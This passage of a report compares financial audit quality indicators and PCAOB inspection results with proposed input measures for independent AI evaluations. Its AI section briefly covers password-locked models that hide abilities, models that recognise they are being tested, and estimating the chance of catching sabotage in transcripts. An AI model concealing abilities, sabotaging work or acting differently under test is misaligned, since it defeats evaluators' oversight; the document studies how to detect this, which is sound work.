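| Simple client, careful auditor | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Difficult client, careful auditor | 3,000 | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| Difficult client, hurried auditor | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Simple client, inefficient auditor | 3,000 | 5% | 80% | 1% |

Suppose most auditors are careful and efficient, so that out of 200 audits, the two careful rows have 90 each and the hurried and inefficient rows have 10 each. On average, 2.4% of the 100 audits that took 1,000 hours will leave an error undetected, compared with 5.5% of the 100 that took 3,000 hours. Someone who compared the audits by hours alone would conclude that longer audits are worse.

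The result changes when clients are separated by difficulty. For difficult clients, the long audits leave a 6% chance of an undetected error, compared with 15% for the short ones. For simple clients, the extra hours come from inefficiency and do not improve the audit. Hours are therefore informative only if the client's difficulty is also known, and even then they can mislead when the firm is inefficient.

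Fees are harder to interpret than hours. Rajgopal and colleagues call the relation between fees and audit failures "bi-directional". A high fee can pay for more work, which should reduce failures. But an auditor may also charge a risky client more in case investors sue, and a high fee can be a sign that the client is too valuable for the auditor to offend. The largest audit firms may be able to charge more because they have few competitors. A lower fee may only mean that the auditor has become more efficient.

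Staffing figures have a similar problem if firms assign their most experienced people to their most difficult clients. Training hours measure attendance rather than learning, and staff can falsify the records.

### Testing the indicators against bad audits

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because an outsider can see some of the risk. A listed company's size, debts, growth and losses are public, so researchers can compare companies that look alike in these respects and test whether an indicator still predicts which ones had bad audits. They have identified the bad audits from inspections and legal cases.

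Aobdia, in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019), used two confidential sets of inspections. In one, PCAOB inspectors had judged individual audits. In the other, accounting firms had judged their own. Aobdia tested 15 measures that academics use for audit quality against both sets. Seven of them were significantly related to the judgements in only one set, and five to neither. Three were related to both:

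- whether the company later restated its accounts;
- whether its profits came out at or just above zero, which can mean that managers adjusted the accounts to avoid reporting a loss;
- the audit fee.

The fee was the only input among the three best measures. This is evidence that inputs can indicate audit quality, but inspectors and firms were both judging whether the auditor had done enough work to support its opinion. An auditor who charges for more hours probably leaves a fuller file, which may satisfy an inspector even when the extra work catches no more errors.

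Measures that seem better than inputs can also be ambiguous. In the earlier paper *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia studied 3,997 audits that the PCAOB inspected between 2003 and 2012. The PCAOB reported a serious fault in 27% of them. One measure was whether the auditor had issued a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that the client may not survive. Other researchers had taken such warnings as a sign of a good auditor, since clients hate them, but Aobdia found that audits with a warning had more faults. The warning gives the auditor some protection in court, so the team may feel safe doing less work, but companies in trouble may also keep worse records and be harder to audit. As mentioned earlier, the measures combined predicted faults only weakly, explaining between 6% and 15% of the likelihood of a fault, depending on the model.

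Rajgopal and colleagues used the SEC enforcement cases and investor lawsuits described earlier to compare 344 company-years (one company's accounts for one year) in which the SEC or investors accused the auditor with 3,935 in which they accused the company's managers but not the auditor. They then tested which of 14 measures predicted each of the six most common allegations, after allowing for the client's size, debt, losses, growth and several other features.

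With all the measures in one model, restatements predicted all six allegations. Several inputs and auditor characteristics also did well:

- Auditors with the largest share of the client's industry in their city faced fewer allegations of five of the six kinds.
- So did auditors who earned a larger share of their fees from the client for auditing, as opposed to tax advice and consulting.
- The very largest accounting firms faced fewer allegations of three kinds, including gathering too little evidence and planning badly.
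- Auditors in their first year with a client also faced fewer allegations of three kinds, perhaps because they work harder on accounts they do not know.

When Rajgopal and colleagues tested firm size without the other measures, controlling for features of the client, their estimate implied that the largest firms had about 58% lower odds of an allegation of insufficient evidence. Including all 14 measures improved the predictions considerably. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model for failures to understand the client's internal controls scored 0.631 with client features alone and 0.805 with the 14 measures added. Some of the 14 are outcomes, such as restatements, so inputs account for only part of the improvement.

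Rajgopal and colleagues measured audit fees as a share of the client's total payments to the auditor. They suggest that fees reflected the auditor's effort in their cases, but this share rises whenever the client buys less consulting, even if the auditor works no harder. It is therefore better evidence about independence than about effort. When they tested the share on its own, it did little to improve the predictions. For example, a higher share was associated with fewer allegations of bad planning, but the model was not significantly better at identifying the accused auditors.

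Every company in the study had been accused of misconduct, so the results show how accused auditors differ from unaccused auditors whose clients were also accused. They are less informative about the difference between a good audit and an average one. Regulators may be less willing to pursue the largest firms, which would make those firms look better than they are. City specialists may also have safer clients, in ways that the public data does not capture.

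The two validation studies disagree about one measure they share. Small profits were associated with worse audits in Aobdia's data, but with fewer allegations in the cases that Rajgopal and colleagues collected. The studies defined the measure slightly differently, and auditors may take extra care with barely profitable companies because they expect trouble. Either way, an indicator that agrees with inspection findings may not agree with lawsuits. Rajgopal and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose measures based on the fault they want to study.

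### When effort changes and the client stays the same

Adjusting for public information never removes all the risk that differences between clients distort the results. An auditor who discovers that the client's records are a mess will work longer hours, and the reason won't appear in any database. A better test would keep the client the same and change only the amount of work.

Something similar happens when accounting firms inspect their own audits. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* follows audit teams before and after these reviews. Teams put in extra effort in the year of the inspection, which made a good rating more likely. There was some evidence that the client's financial reporting also improved that year. Teams that received a good rating then returned to their old level of effort. The study interprets this pattern as a sign that some auditors shirk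 when they do not expect a review. This is good support for the first premise, because the extra work seems to have produced better accounts and an internal review does not in itself make a client riskier.

Teams that received a bad rating worked harder on the same client's later audits. This improved the client's reporting only at firms where the PCAOB had not judged the internal inspection programme deficient. Under a deficient programme, teams may work longer out of fear without learning what they did wrong.

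More hours can accompany worse audits when firms differ in how well they are managed. Aobdia, in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* (2020), compared the largest accounting firms using faults that the PCAOB had found in their quality control, the firm-wide systems meant to keep audits up to standard. Firms with more of these faults spent more hours on their audits and charged about the same fees, but did worse work. An investor who ranked these firms by hours per audit would tend to put the badly run ones at the top, and ranking them by fees would not have separated them.

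Aobdia's finding is about differences between firms, and the study of internal inspections is about changes within a team, so the two are compatible. If a team at a well-run firm spends more hours on a client than it did the year before, it has probably done a better audit, but a firm that spends more hours than its competitors may just be slower.

A fall in hours is harder to interpret. The partner in charge of an audit may need less time after a few years because they know the client's business and records. The team could then report fewer hours each year and still catch as many errors, so the fall would not by itself be a sign of a worse audit.

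The timing of audit work may matter as much as the number of hours. The PCAOB believed that audits are better when more of the work happens before the client's year end, which is partly why it included the allocation of hours in the 2024 rule. An auditor who notices a strange contract in October has months to investigate it, while one who notices it a week before the deadline must either delay the accounts or accept the client's explanation. Daniel Aobdia, Preeti Choudhary and Noah Newberger (2024) have studied two details that total hours don't show, the timing of the work and the role of the mid-level managers who supervise much of an audit from day to day.

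### Comparing similar audits

To work out what a high fee indicates, researchers usually start by estimating what an audit of a given company should cost, based on its size and complexity, and treat anything above that as a premium. Earlier studies disagreed about whether clients who pay a premium get a better audit. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018) argue in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* that those studies mixed different kinds of premium. If auditors differ mainly in how much assurance they provide, a firm that charges more than its competitors for comparable work may be selling a better audit. A high fee on one engagement could instead reflect a problem with that client. Moon and colleagues therefore measured the auditor's own premium separately from the rest, and found that it varied significantly between auditors.

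Investors could learn more from audit hours if firms reported them beside some measure of the client's risk, which is roughly what the PCAOB's investor advisers requested. But the auditor is the best judge of that risk, and an auditor that worked few hours would have a reason to describe its clients as low-risk. A regulator could avoid this problem by using public information to group similar companies and publishing the usual range of hours for each group. Investors could then see if an audit took, for example, half as long as audits of similar companies, and ask why.

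Very low figures would probably be the most useful part of such a disclosure. Even a very efficient firm cannot examine forty subsidiaries in two days, so an extremely short audit of a complicated company is almost certainly a poor one. A very long audit is not necessarily good, because the auditor may have spent the hours on the wrong tests.

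## Access, time and effort as indicators in AI evaluation

AI evaluators could publish figures similar to those the PCAOB wanted from accounting firms, and some specific to AI, such as the computing power they used to bring out a model's abilities. An input indicates audit quality only if, among evaluators examining comparable models, those with more of it find a larger share of the serious flaws. There is no record of bad AI evaluations to test this against, so most of the evidence comes from statistical reasoning and individual cases.

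The table lists six inputs that an evaluator could report. A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test.

| Input | What it would have to predict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which kinds of flaw the evaluator can find | Good reasons to think that some flaws are invisible from outside |
| Calendar time | Whether extra weeks turn up extra flaws | Lengths of single engagements that are hard to compare |
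| Expert hours | Flaws found in models of similar complexity | Mostly borrowed from finance |
| Computing budget for elicitation | How close the measured ability comes to the real one | Experiments on hidden abilities, and simple probability |
| Number of test items | How precise the score is | Statistics |
| Share of transcripts read | The chance of noticing scoring errors and odd behaviour | Probability, and known errors that a reader could have spotted |

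### Access

Access has the strongest case of the six indicators, because an evaluator can only find flaws that leave a trace in what it can see. If a developer fails to monitor half of the models it uses internally, chatting with the public version will not reveal it. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access (sending a model inputs and reading its outputs) is not enough for a rigorous audit. Regulators have also moved toward deeper access. The EU's AI Act mentions access through the ordinary programming interface and "further appropriate technical means". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the change, draft rules would specify that these means include the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

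Access is harder to rate on a scale. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. An evaluator might have the weights of the best-known model and not know that a riskier one exists. They call this problem portfolio blindness. The prompts, filters and tools around a model also change, so the version the evaluator tested may not be the version in use. For some risks, shallow access to every system would be better than deep access to one.

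Who runs the tests also matters. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI institutes. In one 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Swahili, but there is no record of it running a model. An evaluator that does not run the model cannot repeat a test to see whether a strange result happens again. Adan and colleagues also treat computing credits from a provider as only partial control, since the provider can withdraw them.

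*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict them once the evaluator starts following up a worrying finding, though it concedes that nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as accounting standards already do.

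Limited access weakens a report of no problems far more than a report of problems. An evaluator who gets working attack code from a model through the public interface has shown that the model can produce it, even if the evaluator never saw the weights.

### Time and staff hours

Evaluators can easily report how long an engagement lasted, but the number is hard to interpret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment window was four weeks, and METR published the report in May. Readers cannot tell from the window alone how many people worked on the assessment or how much of the work came afterwards.

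METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Because the two projects addressed different questions, comparing 11 weeks on one company with four weeks on four doesn't show which was more thorough, and either could have been too short for its own question.

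Calendar time also includes days when evaluators cannot work because they are waiting for the developer to approve an account or answer a question. Expert hours avoid this problem, but they are as ambiguous for AI evaluators as they are for accountants. Comparing similar engagements would help less than it does in finance, because AI evaluators have completed few so far, and these differ in scope.

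Total hours also don't show what the evaluator spent them on. In published advice summarised by the UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), France's AI evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise first work out which results would matter to a decision. An evaluator may do more good by spending 50 hours on the one question that could stop a release than by spending 500 hours on others.

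### Computing budget for elicitation

The simplest way to put more effort into elicitation is to give the model more attempts. If a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an evaluator that allows only one will probably record a failure. The chance of at least one success is 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty. An attacker who can recognise a success can keep trying, so the evaluator's result, though accurate for one attempt, would be badly misleading about what an attacker could achieve with the model.

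Further training can reveal still more. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built "password-locked" models, which performed badly on a task unless the prompt contained a password. Training such a model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. This suggests that modest effort can reveal a hidden ability. But the researchers had put the ability there and knew when they had recovered all of it. An evaluator of an ordinary model does not know how capable it is, and so cannot tell when to stop.

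The size of the computing budget is a weak indicator by itself, because a good prompt may improve results more than a tenfold increase in computing power, and an evaluator can waste a large budget on a bad prompt. Running the same test at several budgets and publishing all the results would be more informative. Suppose a model's success rate is 20% at one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), 35% at ten million and 50% at a hundred million. The rate is still rising, so the evaluator should not report 50% as the model's limit. If the rates were 48%, 50% and 50%, a larger budget would probably not help, although a different method might.

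Test design can matter as much as effort. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models must find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave its model o3 a version in which each question has a single correct choice. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

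A reader of OpenAI's result would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may no longer have been able to separate the two models. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Still, if the format was the problem, a larger computing budget would not have solved it.

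Evaluators also have to keep raising their effort as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR make this point about abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's. Extra effort may also achieve little if the model recognises that it is being tested, because more runs might only repeat the first misleading answer. Apollo Research (2026) says this is a growing problem.

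### Test items and transcripts

The number of test items is the only input whose effect an outsider can calculate. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, one of the reports that Reed and colleagues reviewed, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. If a model gets about half of 33 independent questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is 17 percentage points either way. With 100 questions the margin would be about 10 points, and with 1,000 about 3. A difference of ten points between two models on the 33-question test could easily be due to chance.

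Detecting rare failures takes far more test items. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a thousand has a 74% chance of getting through 300 test conversations without doing so. Even a perfect record over 300 conversations only lets the evaluator say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, a rate that could be disastrous for a product with millions of users.

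These calculations assume that the items are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same question contain much less information than a thousand different questions. Adding items reduces only random error, so a larger test does not correct for questions that measure the wrong thing.

Reading transcripts helps catch that kind of mistake. Anyone who read a few of the empty replies that τ-bench counted as passes would have seen the problem. For common errors, the number of transcripts read matters far more than the share. If a scoring error affects one transcript in five, someone who reads 20 at random has a 99% chance of seeing it, whether the evaluator has 1,000 transcripts or 100,000.

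The share of transcripts that evaluators read matters for rare behaviour. If a model tries to sabotage its work in 5 of 1,000 runs, someone who reads 10% of the transcripts has a 41% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and someone who reads half has a 97% chance. These figures assume that the reader recognises every attempt. If the reader recognises only half of them, the chance of catching one in a 10% sample falls to about 23%. Evaluators who use AI to read every transcript could report a share of 100%, but that figure would mean little unless they also tested how much the AI missed.

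### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these inputs into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level is meant to indicate how confident an evaluator can be in its conclusions, whether they are good or bad for the developer. The first two levels rely partly on the developer's honesty, while the highest is designed to produce reliable conclusions even if the developer tries to cheat.

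| Level | Time and access | What it should detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions of a model, some with safety filters off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; differences between documents and practice; concealment |
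| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff ignore, in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
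| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon.

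The AAL scale grades an audit by its length, its access and the evaluator's methods, such as repeating a sample of the developer's own tests. The lists of what each level should detect are plausible expert predictions, not measured detection rates. An unskilled team could spend six months with AAL-2 access, follow every listed procedure and still miss negligence that a better team would have found. The higher levels call for accredited evaluators, which should exclude some unskilled teams if the accreditation tests skill.

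Real engagements may also fall between levels. METR's work at Anthropic seems to fit AAL-2 because it lasted 11 weeks and included interviews and internal data, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Readers would learn more from a separate description of each input than from a single label, which would hide these limits.

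### Standards for access and reporting

Two standards from 2025 encourage such descriptions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published one of them, AEF-1, in December. The Forum's founding members include METR, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of it.

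As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 sets four conditions for a credible independent evaluation:

- enough technical access, which means at least open-ended questioning of the model and ideally a view of its internals;
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- the freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

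Words like "enough" leave a lot to judgement, and evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) discusses two METR reports from 2026 that include AEF-1 checklists. The critique is mostly about conflicts of interest, but it also illustrates a general weakness of checklists, since an evaluator can answer every question truthfully and still leave out something important that no question covers. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on evaluators working inside companies to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work.

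The other standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers what a report should disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. The checklist includes the number of test items, the exact version of the model, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the time allowed for interpreting the results before release. It has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives (such as those for human or automatic grading) is counted once.

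Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, they found that:

- 8 of the 23 criteria were fully met at least once;
- another 8 were partly met;
- 7 were not met by any report.

Individual tests scored much lower than this combined score. No test in the Gemini report even partly met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and none in the Claude report even partly met more than 11 of 23. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation, which readers need to judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak attempt to elicit its capabilities. None stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

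These reports came out before STREAM, so their writers could not have followed it, and practice may have improved since. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were unusually open. The reports also describe the developers' own tests, so the count is not direct evidence about outside evaluators. It does show that, even among the more open developers, a reader often could not find the inputs and so could not use them to judge quality.

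An evaluator could fully describe a poor test, though the description would at least let an informed reader see that it was poor. STREAM, for example, assesses whether a report gives the number of test items, not whether there were enough of them.

### Equal access, unequal skill

The detection rate has two parts, which explains why an input can be essential and still be a poor measure of quality:

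detection rate = share of flaws within reach × share of those that the evaluator finds

Access, time and computing power mostly determine the first part. The second depends on what the evaluator does with them.

Suppose 20 of 200 models each have a serious flaw. A good tester could find 10 of these flaws through the public interface, but the other 10 show up only in the weights or the developer's logs. A skilled evaluator finds 80% of the flaws its access can reveal, and an unskilled one finds 30%. Both have the same time and budget, report everything they find and raise no false alarms.

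| Evaluator | Access | Flaws found, out of 20 | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Full | 16 | 80% | 2.2% |
| Unskilled | Full | 6 | 30% | 7.2% |
| Skilled | Public interface | 8 | 40% | 6.3% |
| Unskilled | Public interface | 3 | 15% | 8.6% |

The two evaluators with full access would report the same access, time and budget, but the skilled one finds nearly three times as many flaws as the unskilled one. The skilled evaluator also finds more flaws through the public interface than the unskilled one does with full access, so ranking the four by access would put the second and third in the wrong order. However, the skilled evaluator could not find more than 50% of the flaws through the public interface, however hard it worked.

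METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much an evaluation depends on judgement even when the evaluator has access to the developer's records. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. But Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same data and 11 weeks to study it might have chosen a different headline figure.

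Readers also cannot easily check METR's judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on the missing material, and it did so. METR therefore had much better access to the evidence than readers did, and a high score for access would have described only METR's access.

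As in finance, inputs are most useful as indicators when they are very low. If an evaluator had only a few days with the public interface, a reader can dismiss its claim that a determined attacker would get nothing from the model, even if the evaluator is highly skilled. If the evaluator had full access and plenty of time, the reader would still need evidence that it finds flaws when they are there.

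## What inspections of finished audits show

An inspector who reads the file of a finished audit can see how the auditor used its time and access, which cannot be learned from the published hours. An inspection finding is a fault the inspector identifies in how the auditor did the work, and it is the closest thing finance has to a direct judgement of an audit. But the number of findings depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. In 2026 the largest US accounting firms received such good inspection results that a dispute began over whether to believe them.

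### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* and the PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures* describe the inspectors' work, and federal law and SEC rules set out how a firm can contest the result. An inspection goes through six steps:

1. The inspectors choose which audits to examine. They pick most of them because the risk of a material error looks high, and some at random. The firm has no say in the choice.
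2. In each audit they select certain areas, most often the client's revenue. They read the working papers on those areas and interview the audit team.
3. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and may read more documents. If they still suspect it, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing.
4. The PCAOB decides whether the fault belongs in Part I.A of its report. This part is for faults so serious that, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.
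5. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge the findings before the PCAOB's board, which may change them. After the board issues its final report, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, which the SEC may refuse.
6. The PCAOB publishes the report with the firm's response attached. Criticisms of the firm's quality control go into a separate Part II, which stays private if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

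The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. Such a finding concerns the evidence behind the auditor's opinion, so the accounts themselves may still be correct. Few findings lead to a restatement, and the auditor may have done the missing work since.

### The Big Four's results

The Big Four accounting firms are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC. They audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. In the table, each firm's rates for 2023 to 2025 come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), and the rates for 2022 come from Brasseur (2024).

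| Inspection cycle | Deloitte | EY | KPMG | PwC | Big Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17% | 46% | 30% | 9% | 26% |
| 2023 | 21% | 37% | 26% | 18% | 26% |
| 2024 | 14% | 28% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 2025 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 9% | 8% |

The fall in EY's deficiency rate from 37% to 28% and then to 5% stands out most. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the four firms in 2025, so 5% means about three deficient audits at EY, compared with about eight at KPMG. In samples this small, a difference of five audits could easily be due to chance, so the 2025 rates are a poor basis for choosing between the two firms.

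The fall in the combined rate is too large for that explanation. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together and 1 in 6,000 for EY. Such calculations treat the inspected audits as random samples, but inspectors choose most of them deliberately. The calculations therefore rule out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose.

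The rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It more than doubled from 2020 to 2022, then fell by more than two thirds over the next three years. Firms with thousands of auditors rarely change how they work that quickly, so at least some of the movement in both directions probably came from the inspectors or their choice of audits.

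### The dispute over the 2025 results

The firms say that their audits improved. EY told Ho and Flook that its deficiency rate was a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and staff. EY has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the four firms' combined rate had started to fall a year earlier. Deficiency rates also fell at weaker firms, from 86% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 at BDO, the fifth of the six largest, and from 54% to 33% at Grant Thornton.

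Even so, the improvement in 2025 was larger than the earlier trend would suggest. The Big Four's combined rate fell to 8%, while the CLS Blue Sky Blog post calculates that the trend would have brought it down to between 14% and 17%. The post also notes that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement on the same day as that year's inspection reports, but published no such study with the August 2026 reports. A staff update followed in October, and the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, then said the regulator was still working to identify what had produced the results (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

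The fall may also reflect a change in which audits inspectors select. Suppose they report deficiencies in 35% of difficult audits and 5% of easy ones. If half the audits they choose are difficult, the overall rate is 20%. To lower it to 8% through selection alone, they would have to cut the share of difficult audits from half to a tenth. Someone would probably notice a shift that large, but a smaller one could account for part of the fall. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the accounting industry's own association, the Center for Audit Quality, also cautions that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

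The third explanation is that the regulator became more lenient. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to reduce its staff. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant wants a fresh look at inspections that could "avoid unnecessary inspection findings". The law firm suggests that auditors reconsider how they respond to inspectors. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and that fines halved. But disciplinary cases are separate from inspections, so this drop is only indirect evidence that the inspectors became more lenient.

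The timing only partly supports leniency as an explanation. In September 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, announced that preliminary results already showed fewer serious faults (Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025). The new chairman did not take office until February 2026, so the new leadership cannot have caused that early improvement. But the new leadership was in place when the board approved the final reports, and firms can still have findings removed at that stage.

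The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that this may have happened. All four firms' reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A successful challenge to the draft could explain the delays. The post considers intervention by the PCAOB's board more likely than intervention by the SEC, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted version of a report while the SEC reviews it, and no redacted reports appeared. It acknowledges that the theory requires "piling one speculation on top of another". The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential, so the public cannot check the theory.

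Results for firms outside the Big Four are evidence against the simplest version of each explanation. The table shows the PCAOB's rates for other kinds of firm, as reported by Jha.

| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
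| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

The rate for non-US members of the global networks rose slightly, which suggests that the PCAOB did not become more lenient with everyone. Small US firms improved a lot, which suggests that it did not favour only the largest and most influential firms, and EY's investment cannot explain the improvement at small firms. Regulators in other countries did not see a general improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that their international survey found slightly more faulty audits in 2025 than in 2024. The most plausible reading of these figures is a mixture of real improvement and fewer published findings, but the proportions cannot be worked out from them.

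### One rate, several explanations

Nobody can work out those proportions from the deficiency rate itself, because the rate is the product of two unknown numbers:

reported deficiency rate = share of inspected audits that are deficient × inspectors' detection rate

The inspectors' detection rate here is the share of deficient audits that end up with a published finding. It falls if inspectors overlook more faults or if the board removes more findings after a challenge. If 8% of inspected audits have a published finding, it could be that 40% were deficient and the detection rate was 20%, or that about 12% were deficient and the detection rate was 65%. The next table gives three ways the share of audits with a published finding could have fallen from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025.

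| What changed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the audits | 31% deficient, 65% of those caught | 12% deficient, 65% caught |
| Only the inspections | 40% deficient, 50% caught | 40% deficient, 20% caught |
| Both | 40% deficient, 50% caught | 25% deficient, 32% caught |

An investor would be much safer in the first case than in the second, where the audits did not improve at all.

The formula also assumes that every finding is correct, but the SEC's talk of unnecessary findings implies that some are not. Suppose that in both 2024 and 2025, 12% of audits were deficient and inspectors caught 65% of those, but that they also wrongly criticised 14% of the sound audits in 2024 and none in 2025. The reported rate would fall from 20% to 8% because the inspections had improved, even though the audits were no better.

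### A study designed to separate the two

In *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, Liu and Matsuno (2026) propose a way to separate auditors' behaviour from inspectors' behaviour. The paper is a study plan and has no estimates from real data yet. In their model, an accounting firm chooses high or low effort, which determines how likely it is to have a deficiency. The PCAOB then detects and reports any deficiency with a probability that depends on the firm's record. Firms with a deficiency at their last inspection face closer scrutiny at the next one.

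Nobody can observe effort directly, so Liu and Matsuno plan to estimate it from audit hours. They would predict each firm's hours from the number, size and industries of its clients, and classify firms that worked longer than predicted as high-effort. Because hours are an unreliable guide to effort, they would assume that this classification is right 70% of the time, correct the results for the expected errors, and then repeat the analysis with other accuracy rates. They would compare the findings for high- and low-effort firms, with both good and bad records, to work out how much of the difference comes from effort and how much from scrutiny.

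Raw deficiency rates can make a low-effort audit firm look better than a high-effort one. In the model's illustrative example, a low-effort firm has a 60% chance of a deficiency and a high-effort firm has a 20% chance. Inspectors catch 23% of deficiencies at firms with a clean record and 90% at firms with a bad one. A low-effort firm with a clean record therefore has a 13.8% chance of a reported deficiency, while a high-effort firm with a bad record has an 18% chance.

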